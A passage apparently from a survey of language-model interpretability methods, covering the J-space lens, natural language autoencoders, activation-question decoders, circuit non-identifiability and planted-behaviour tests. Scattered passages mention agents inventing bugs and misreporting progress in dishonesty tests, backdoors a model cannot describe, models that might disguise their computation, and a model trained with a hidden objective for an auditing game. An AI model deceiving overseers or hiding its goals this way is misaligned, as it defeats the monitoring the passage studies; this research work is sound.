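A readable list of words doesn't prove that the model uses them, so the researchers also edited the activations. Each token has a direction in the residual stream, given by its row of *W*<sub>*U*</sub> *J*, that on average makes the model more likely to write that token. To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each direction an activation contains and exchange the amounts. For example, if the direction for "spider" were (1, 0, 0) and the one for "ant" were (0, 1, 0), the activation (5, 1, 7) would become (1, 5, 7).

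Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and replacing "spider" with "ant" in its activations changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that each required one unspoken step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the direction for "spider" might change the answer only because that direction contains a little of "eight". To test this, the team swapped either the unspoken step ("spider") or the answer ("eight") at different depths and compared the effects. Swapping the step took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model first represents the spider and then uses it to find the number. When Nanda repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective for some prompts, so overlap with the answer remains a possible,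 simpler explanation for those prompts.

Different parts of the model can also use the same word. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It failed mostly when the original word was only weakly present, and it worked poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers some other way, or represent them in directions that don't match their tokens.

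The team calls the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can describe its J-space component. They split representations of concepts into this component and the remainder, then swapped each separately:

| Test | Variation in the J-space component | Success when swapping it | Success when swapping the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming an item the model has chosen | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
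| Answering through an unspoken step | about 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

The first test counted as a success if the new item entered the model's five most likely outputs, and the second if the new answer came first. The first result is not very surprising, since the researchers chose these directions for their effect on the model's output. The second is stronger evidence, because there was no obvious reason for a direction chosen to promote "spider" to control a number. Most of the remaining 28% also depended on the J-space, since success fell to 6% when the team held the relevant word directions at their original values.

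A training experiment supports the same link between what a model could say and how it reasons. The team interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked questions such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained it to give thoughtful answers. They then tested it without interruptions, in situations where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but the same suppression had no effect on the model before this training.

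### What the model can do without these words

The team also suppressed the ten strongest word directions at every token across a range of layers. They left alone any word the model was likely to write next, since removing those would directly damage its output. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero.

Many other abilities survived. The model could still classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical, find answers in a passage and do well on multiple-choice exams. It did worse than an undamaged Haiku 4.5 at translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, probably because the text then held results that it would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

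In the experiment, scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, also fell below Haiku's level. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, but the TriviaQA result doesn't support such a neat division. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

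The distinction is more convincing in experiments that use one piece of information in several ways. In one, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's activations while it processed a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Information about the language evidently takes another route to the part of the model that writes the next word.

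Line lengths showed an even clearer separation between doing a task and answering questions about it. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the break. When Claude was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

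### How much the lens leaves unnamed

In the middle layers, about 25 word directions are typically active at once. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Combined with the abilities that survive suppression, this suggests that most of a model's processing lies outside what this lens can translate into words. *J-Space* notes that the 10% figure doesn't mean these directions occupy a tenth of the model's dimensions or carry a tenth of its information.

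Other methods can read some of the information outside the J-space. Most features that a sparse autoencoder finds overlap little with the J-space, and many of these deal with syntax or bookkeeping. The model also uses the line length, for example, which doesn't appear as a word but which a probe might still find.

The lens also misses things that do have names. It has one direction per token, so "prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". Gurnee and colleagues propose an extension to longer phrases but expect others can improve it. The lens also doesn't show how the words in a readout relate, so a readout containing "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't tell us who bit whom. Some readouts make no sense to anyone, and those from the first third of the network are mostly noise. The team doesn't know whether those early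 layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there.

The lens could miss an unsafe habit, because a habit that training has made automatic might never pass through the J-space. A developer who finds no suspicious words has learned only that none appeared in the part of the activation that the lens can decode.

Nanda, working outside Anthropic, reproduced the core claims on Qwen and found that the lens works well even when averaged over just 10 prompts of 128 tokens, so building it takes little compute. In the original paper's quantitative tests, the lens had only a small advantage over the logit lens when the team counted effects on just the next token, so most of the improvement comes from including effects on later tokens. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and give many false positives, and would use it mainly to generate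 hypotheses. Gurnee and colleagues also compare the J-space to a theory of human consciousness, but the measurements above don't depend on that comparison.

### Describing an activation in sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can express more than a list of tokens can. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea of a sparse autoencoder, using English in place of a list of features (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One model, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. A second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the squared error of the prediction.

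The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an instruction to describe the activation, which is inserted in place of a token's usual starting vector. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It learns by regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

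Starting directly from copies didn't work because the verbaliser wrote nonsense, and some early runs turned into garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The team therefore first trained the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read pieces of text and described what a language model "must be thinking about" at the end of each. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from this way of writing.

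After the first stage alone, the autoencoders explained about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. By the end of training, those for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60% to 80%. A summary of the preceding text is evidently enough to reach about half of the final score, so a good reconstruction doesn't mean that the description contains much about the model's own processing.

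The team also scored the descriptions on five kinds of checkable information, such as facts about a user that the text implied. All three autoencoders improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. The one for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. A language model that read only the original text would probably do well on these tests too.

Editing a description is a stronger test. Claude Opus 4.6 read the line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then added the difference between the two to Claude's activation. Claude then ended its next line with "mouse" or "house" instead only about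 half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude for an odd number, while a line of code specified a reward for even ones. Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't contain the answer, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word. But Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

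### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out what the descriptions claimed about the original text and check it. They report that verbalisers make false claims at a "substantial rate", which stays roughly the same throughout training.

Descriptions usually get the general subject right but are less reliable about names, quotations and other details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but said the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage never named. In the rhyming example, a description quoted a nonexistent introduction to the poem.

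Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although this effect is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. False claims about the right subject help the reconstruction more than unrelated ones do. If the reconstructor associates the chronicle's name with Korean history, for example, the name moves the reconstruction in the right direction whether or not the text contains it.

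This pattern gives some support to an objection by Šekrst and Geld (2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the description is true. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "Paris" whenever the activation was about Rome, and "Rome" whenever it was about Paris. If the reconstructor learned the same convention, it could reconstruct every activation perfectly even though all the descriptions were false.

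Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French. These changes reduced the quality of reconstruction only slightly, so a code based on word choice or order is unlikely. The tests wouldn't detect the convention about the two cities, because a French translation would keep the names swapped, but checking the descriptions against the original text would. The objection is therefore strongest for claims that nobody can check against the text, such as what a model believes or intends.

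Edits help test those claims, but they don't settle them either. Šekrst and Geld accept that changing "reward" to "penalty" shows a causal connection between the activation and Claude's choice. But they point out that the activation might represent a belief, the instructions in the prompt or a tendency to give certain answers, and that the edit could have the same effect in each case. The verbaliser also learned its style from summaries in which Claude imagined what another model was thinking, so when it writes that a model "suspects" something, the word may come from those summaries.

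The team recommends reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important with another method. For example, when Claude ignored a wrong result from a calculator tool and reported 491, the descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer. An attribution graph then showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool replied.

These descriptions require a lot of computation, which limits how widely they can be used. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens of output, so it is impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

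An NLA also reads only one layer at a time, so its descriptions can't show how one activation leads to the next. Hao proposes in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* that a similar pair of models could learn to describe what happens between two layers.

### Asking an activation a question

Someone who wants to know one particular thing may prefer a decoder that answers questions. LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, trains a language model to do this. The researchers give a model an instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, and save activations from the conversation that follows. Because they know the instruction, they can write questions and correct answers about each activation. The decoder then learns to answer the questions from the activation alone.

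Karvonen and colleagues call such decoders activation oracles. They found that the decoders answer questions better if they first learn to reconstruct text from activations. In one version of this training, called PastLens, the decoder learns to reproduce up to 50 tokens that came before the activation. The explainers that learned to describe another model's directions and predict the effects of removing hints belong to the same broad family.

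These decoders can learn only from cases with known answers, while an NLA can learn from activations alone. A decoder's answer can also be skewed by the question. If someone asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the decoder can give a plausible reply without finding anything about Russia in the activation. A mention of Russia in an NLA's description is better evidence because no one asked about it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. The descriptions led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

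Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the approaches by training their own question-answering decoders. Decoders that started from an NLA did better than one that started from plain Opus 4.6. PastLens training often worked about as well and took less compute, but decoders given a lot of it sometimes tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question.

All of the decoders had serious weaknesses. Rewording a question could move the scores by 10% in either direction. In one test, a decoder was asked to explain an answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, and it gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The team used a single narrow set of training questions, so better decoders are probably possible.

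### Whether words must lose information

*The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (2026) argues that language can be an unreliable way to understand what happens inside a model. This applies to the text a model writes and to linguistic features that researchers extract from its activations. A stronger version of this claim is that any verbal description of an activation must lose information.

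Part of this is a theorem. Let *X* be the original text, *h* an activation and *z* a description that depends only on *h*, apart from random choices in the wording. Then

*I*(*X*; *z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *h*),

where *I*(*X*; *z*) is the number of bits that the description reveals about the text. A description can make information easier to find, but it can't add any. If it names a chronicle that the activation doesn't identify, the name is a guess based on what the verbaliser already knew.

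The theorem allows the two sides to be equal, so it doesn't prove that a description must lose something. Counting possible descriptions doesn't prove it either. With GPT-2's vocabulary, each token can carry at most 15.6 bits, so a description of 500 tokens can carry about 7,800. An activation of 768 16-bit numbers has room for 12,288, but a model doesn't produce every possible activation. Its weights and the preceding text determine each one. If that text is 100 tokens long, quoting it is a complete description, because anyone with the weights could use it to calculate the activation exactly.

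Such a quotation would preserve all the information without explaining it, much like a complete trace of the forward pass. A useful description has to leave some information out, and whether that matters depends on what someone wants to know.

The share of an activation's variation that a description explains is a poor guide to how well it predicts the model's behavior. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers. The first depends on the topic and has a variance of 99, and the second determines whether the model will follow an instruction and has a variance of 1. A description that conveys only the first number explains 99% of the variation but doesn't help predict whether the model will follow the instruction, while one that conveys only the second explains 1% and is enough to predict this with certainty.

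In real models, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations, yet changing it often changes the answer to a question that requires an unstated intermediate step. However, the J-space readout doesn't include the number needed to predict where Claude will end a line.

The loss is most worrying when nobody knows which question to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations, and a fluent description of everything else would not reveal the omission.

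## Whether a model's computation has one correct explanation

Even if an explanation leaves out nothing important, a different explanation may pass the same tests. Statisticians call an answer identifiable when the evidence rules out every other answer. Correct outputs rarely narrow the possible explanations to one, as the clock and pizza networks showed, and researchers turned to interventions partly in the hope that these would. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and three co-authors tested whether interventions do, using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation.

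### Every explanation of a tiny network

One of the networks had learned XOR, a function that takes two bits and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The team tried to explain this network in two ways. The first was to find a circuit and then work out what its neurons compute. The second was to start with an algorithm and search the network for places that could carry out its steps.

Circuit error is the share of inputs for which a circuit alone gives a different answer from the full network. XOR has only four inputs, so a single mistake means an error of 25%. In this one network, 85 circuits had an error of 0. A reading of a circuit assigns a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in a way that fits its activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

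A small hand-built network shows how a neuron can have several interpretations. Given bits *a* and *b*, the network computes *p* = *a* + *b* and *q* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), then outputs *p* − 2*q*.

| *a*, *b* | *p* | *q* | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If both 1 and 2 count as "true", *p* computes OR. If only 2 counts as true, *p* computes AND, but then *p* and *q* have the same truth values in the first two rows, whose outputs differ, so this reading can't explain the output. If 0 counts as true and the other values as false, *p* computes "neither", which works just as well as OR. "Neither" and OR differ only in labelling, so having both explanations isn't a problem. The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss because they consist of different parts of the network, although some may just be a smaller circuit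 with unnecessary neurons added.

Researchers score a proposed algorithm by interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps that produce the result the algorithm predicts. Suppose an algorithm computes *u* = *a* OR *b* and *v* = *a* AND *b*, and answers 1 if *u* is 1 and *v* is 0. To test whether *p* stands for *u*, a researcher takes *p* = 2 from a run on (1, 1) and puts it into a run on (0, 0). The same swap in the algorithm gives *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, so the predicted answer is 1. The network's output is 2 − 0 = 2, which counts as 1 if the cut-off is 0.5. The network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs, both in this test and in the same test of whether *q* stands for *v*, so the accuracy is 100%.

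Another algorithm checks whether the bits are equal and then gives the opposite answer. If *p* and *q* together represent the result of that check, copying both from another run always produces that run's output, as this algorithm predicts, so it also scores 100%. An algorithm that checks separately whether only *a* is 1 and whether only *b* is 1 fails, because *p* and *q* have the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The test therefore rules out some algorithms, but more than one can pass it.

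Two candidate algorithms had a total of 159 perfect mappings to the trained XOR network. Larger networks had more explanations, presumably because spare neurons provide more alternative routes. Networks that learned several tasks had fewer, because this leaves less spare capacity. A language model has a huge number of neurons and performs a huge number of tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

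### Why the smallest circuit can be the wrong one

"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability", by Méloux and colleagues, defines identifiability for explanations in general. An investigator defines a task by choosing a set of questions about the model, a set of admissible explanations and a measure of error. The questions may concern ordinary runs or interventions. Each explanation is scored by its average error over the questions, as in the working measure of the mechanism gap, and the task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest score. If every question is a swap and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1, interchange-intervention accuracy is one minus the average error.

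In their smallest example, two nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy an input bit, *X*. The output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit is a subset of the nodes, with the others fixed at 0.

| | Errors on ordinary inputs | *X* = 0, *A* set to 1 | *X* = 0, *B* set to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real network | – | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with *A* only | None | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with *B* only | None | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with *A* and *B* | None | 1 | 1 |

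All three circuits are perfect on ordinary inputs. Researchers usually prefer the smallest circuit that works, but following that rule here would mean discarding the only one that also predicts the results of the interventions, and simplicity gives no reason to choose between the other two, *A* and *B*. Testing the circuits on the interventions rules out both *A* and *B*. Adding questions can only remove candidates from the set of perfect explanations. In a large network, however, backup routes may be used only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will reveal them.

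Language models have such alternatives too. Goodfire used a riddle about *The Lion King* to illustrate its case that neurons are readable. Removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer from "Scar" to "Simba", the character it needs to identify before it can reach Scar. Removing 18 random neurons did not have this effect. Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* The study used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which have only 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 subsets, so it could test them all.

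For each two-step question, Yavuz ran the model on the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into the run on the full question. A group of neurons "flips" the answer if the model then scores the intermediate name above the correct answer.

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest group that flips an answer | Flipped questions where two separate groups each suffice |
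| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Random neurons never flipped an answer. But in more than half of the questions where the answer flipped, two groups with no neurons in common could each flip it. The search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so there may be more groups outside them. Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, including one in which no single connection was necessary.

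Some of these results may have little to do with rival mechanisms. Separate groups of neurons existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results. A small change can reverse a narrow lead, and many small groups of neurons can produce one. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the lead in a typical case, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the computation, and the neurons don't necessarily represent Simba.

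### Maps that can fit anything

In the hand-built XOR network, each neuron could stand for one step of an algorithm. In larger networks the result of a step may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply a map that expresses the activation in new coordinates, and then swap those. Distributed alignment search, the method behind the dispute over dormant pathways, trains such a map. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation, but the underlying theory of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task, with a perfect score. They make five assumptions:

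- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption almost certainly holds for a randomly initialised transformer, if we ignore rounding error. The third assumption can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly all their tokens.

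The proof builds the algorithm into the map. It numbers the four XOR inputs from 1 to 4 and uses a map that turns the activation for input *i* into the coordinates (*i*, *i*). Either coordinate is enough to identify the input, so either can stand for any step. One algorithm computes *u* = *a* OR *b* and *v* = *a* AND *b*. Copying the first coordinate from the run on input 4, where *a* = *b* = 1, into the run on input 1, where *a* = *b* = 0, gives (4, 1), which no input produces. The algorithm takes *u* = 1 from input 4 and *v* = 0 from input 1, so it predicts 1. To match that prediction, the map can translate (4, 1) back into any unused activation for which the rest of the network outputs 1.

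Of the 16 combinations, 12 are mixed, and the map can treat them all this way, whatever the network originally did. The argument still works for the infinite set of possible texts because that set is countable and real numbers outnumber any countable set, so some activations always remain unused. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer. Sutter and colleagues describe the resulting map as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could train such a map from limited data.

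In practice, training often finds such a map anyway. The team used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm that checks whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA before choosing a name. With a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a random network can't solve the task. But the network still passes the sentence along in scrambled form, so the map can apparently learn to do the task itself.

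However, the map failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data. We would expect this if the map works like a codebook, so testing on new inputs is one of the better ways to guard against explanations of this kind.

Another defence is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and its score roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. A random network can therefore fail this test. Even so, the linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map too had learned some of the task.

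The restriction has a drawback, which appeared in a small network trained to compare two pairs of items and output whether both pairs match or both differ. With a linear map, the accuracy of two proposed algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, while with a non-linear map it stayed close to perfect in every layer. The third layer may still hold the results of the comparisons in a form that a linear map can't recover, which someone using only linear maps could miss. Alternatively, the non-linear map may have recomputed the results. The accuracy of a third algorithm stayed near 50% with every map, probably because even the non-linear map was too small to achieve what the theorem allows.

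Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but acknowledge that they can't justify this formally. Researchers who train probes had the same argument years earlier about how powerful a probe can be before it computes the answer itself, and they never fully resolved it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation, which other criteria have to supplement. That seems right, because a perfect score with an unrestricted map is no evidence that the model uses a given algorithm, while a good score with a simple map on new inputs is some evidence.

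### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. A researcher runs the whole method on the trained network and on *B* networks of the same design with random weights. If *k* of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

This is the usual *p*-value. If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none of 20 match, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test needn't take much computation.

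They applied it to probes, using 100 random networks for each. They averaged the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, over each film review and trained probes to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but the team could not statistically distinguish the trained model from the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random networks only in the middle layers.

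BERT may still have the information despite these results. A random network also receives a vector for each word, and words such as "dreadful" are very informative by themselves. The comparison measures how much the trained layers add to what the words already provide. In a test on place names in Pythia-160M, a linear probe on the word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. After a pass through random layers the figure was about 38%, and with the trained layers it was slightly higher. The late layers' contribution was statistically clear, but a comparison with guessing would have made it look much larger.

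A control has to match the claim being made. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to 0. Setting all 12 to 0 cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons changed it very little. The neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and the result was similar on new questions. This evidence is convincing by the usual standards, but when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. The values were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons evidently supply something the model always needs for this task, and there is no sign that they carry information about a particular capital, such as Paris. Random neurons were the wrong control for that claim, and only swapping values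 between questions revealed this.

Sparse autoencoders need such controls too. According to Madsen and colleagues, recent work found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different lists of features, and that random baselines match fully trained autoencoders in some probing and editing tests.

Comparisons with random networks remove false discoveries, but they can't help us choose between two explanations that are both better than chance. In the network with two copies of *X*, circuit *A* and circuit *B* would each outperform random networks, no matter how many were tested.

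### What "unknowable" can mean

People who call language models unknowable sometimes appeal to Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s about computer programs. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a certain word. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. But the theorem depends on programs being able to run forever and use unlimited memory.

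A language model with fixed weights is much more limited. Each forward pass ends after a known number of steps, and the input length is capped. GPT-2's limit is 1,024 tokens, which allows about 10<sup>4814</sup> possible inputs of full length. In principle, someone could run all of them and settle any question about the model's outputs. That would take far too much computation to ever be done, but the questions are still decidable. The theorem can apply again if a model works as an agent with unlimited time and external storage. Even then, it concerns what a program computes rather than how, so it has little bearing on mechanisms.

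Computing time is a more serious obstacle. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the network for a particular input. An algorithm could answer this question for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size if and only if P = NP, which remains an open question. The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on all inputs. Limiting the network to a few layers, or accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest, does not make the problem easy. Counting the circuits, as the XOR study did, is also intractable in general.

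Adolfi and colleagues proved these worst-case results for multilayer perceptrons, the type of network that makes up the feed-forward part of a transformer. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this because existing search methods give such uneven results, but that is an empirical judgement, not part of the proof. The earlier objection to worst-case arguments also applies here.

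They also show that some less ambitious questions are easy, such as finding a circuit that reproduces the output and a neuron whose removal breaks that circuit. For GPT-2 Small, someone could list the 36,864 neurons and look for the point in the list at which switching off one more changes the output. Halving the range each time would find that point in about 16 tests, assuming the output changes when all the neurons are off. The circuit may contain thousands of neurons that do nothing, which is consistent with automated searches often returning circuits larger than necessary. Checking a small chosen set of neurons for redundancy is also feasible, as in Yavuz's test of 4,096 subsets.

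Unlimited computing power wouldn't remove non-uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues prove it for their two-copy network when the questions concern only ordinary inputs, and Sutter and colleagues prove it for unrestricted maps. The XOR study found it by counting, and Yavuz measured it for particular groups of neurons. Nobody has proved that every question about a language model's mechanism has several equally good answers, and the two-copy network shows that adding the right interventions can remove a question's ambiguity.

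The remaining possibility is that the correct explanation exists but doesn't fit human concepts. No theorem supports this. Méloux and colleagues cite evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, far fewer than the neurons a language model needs for one token. But people can also learn new concepts. The pizza algorithm, which had no name before 2023, takes only a few paragraphs to explain.

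All of these results concern networks that happen to be hard to explain. A model that learned during training to disguise its computation could be even harder to explain.

### Whether uniqueness matters

The philosophical dispute is whether a network implements one true algorithm. Méloux and colleagues take the pragmatic view that an explanation is a useful model for predicting and controlling the network. They point out that realists, who believe there is one true algorithm, need identifiability even more than pragmatists do, because the evidence has to single out that algorithm.

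In practice, the number of surviving explanations matters less than whether they would lead to different decisions. Suppose the two-copy network's output is harmful. Circuit *A* and circuit *B* both correctly predict when it will occur, so a monitor can use either. But if a developer believes in circuit *A* and disables only node *A*, the behaviour will continue. Removing a behaviour therefore requires knowing every pathway that can produce it, and a report that either pathway suffices is more useful than one circuit chosen arbitrarily. Many published analyses present one candidate circuit without saying whether there are others.

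Researchers can rule out more candidate explanations by combining tests that have different weaknesses. Swaps between runs distinguish *A* from *B*, new names expose a map that works like a codebook, and values from other questions expose neurons that are needed regardless of the question. An explanation that passes all of these tests has fewer rivals than one that has passed the same kind of test many times. But the tests researchers think of may all miss the same alternative.

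A more radical approach is to train models whose computation can be understood directly. In 2025 OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were small enough to understand, but greater sparsity made the models less capable, and OpenAI had trouble keeping larger versions interpretable.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs instead built named concepts into Steerling-8B, the model that the clinical triage study tried to correct. They labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts and placed a concept module between the main network and the output. The logit of a token *y* is then exactly

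logit of *y* = Σ φ<sub>*c*</sub>(*y*) + ρ(*y*),

where φ<sub>*c*</sub>(*y*) is the contribution of concept *c* and ρ(*y*) is a remainder that no concept accounts for. With invented numbers, the word "goal" might have a logit of 6, made up of 3.5 from sport, 1 from journalism and a remainder of 1.5. Removing the sport concept at this point must lower the logit by 3.5, because the model has no other way of computing it.

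They call a model inherently interpretable for a given kind of explanation if the explanation meets their two conditions for faithfulness and three more. The explanation's variables must take part in computing the output, the human descriptions of those variables must be accurate, and the variables must account for a large enough share of the output, with the remainder reported. This addresses one source of non-uniqueness. Two equally accurate ordinary models can yield contradictory explanations for the same input, whereas every model trained by this recipe uses the same list of concepts and adds them up in the same way.

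The formula guarantees much less about what the concepts mean. A variable labelled "sport" may also carry information about gender, which would make the label misleading even though the arithmetic is right. In the triage study, adjusting the relevant concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones. The formula also covers only the computation after the main network. It can show that the sport concept raised the logit of "goal", but how the earlier layers identified the text as being about sport is as open a question as in any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

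The loss in performance seems moderate. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models had more training, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the shortfall comes from the concepts. The company's scaling experiments are better evidence. In them, adding the concept module caused a small, constant penalty across a thousandfold range of computation. The module takes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the company expects it to take up less than 1% in the largest models, although nobody has yet trained a model that large with the module.

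## Testing the methods on planted behaviours and in audits before release

When two explanations of an ordinary language model disagree, there is no known correct answer to check them against. Researchers can instead build a model with a known mechanism or behaviour and test whether a method recovers it. They can write the mechanism themselves, or train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask investigators to find it.

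### Networks built from a known program

Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers published in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Suppose the program calculates, at each token, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The compiled network can do this with one attention head that attends equally to every token so far and averages a number that is 1 at each x and 0 elsewhere. After "x y x x", the average is 3/4. A method for finding circuits is wrong if it returns some other component instead of this head.

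The hand-built XOR network was a smaller test of the same kind, and it showed that even a network with a known construction can have more than one correct description. Compiled networks are also far tidier than trained ones, because Tracr gives each quantity in the program its own directions in the residual stream. A method that works on a compiled network may therefore still fail on a language model, where features share directions, though a method that fails even on a compiled network is probably not worth trying on a language model.

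### A model with a hidden motive

For a more realistic test, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game" in 2025. They trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, then asked investigators who didn't know the objective to find it.

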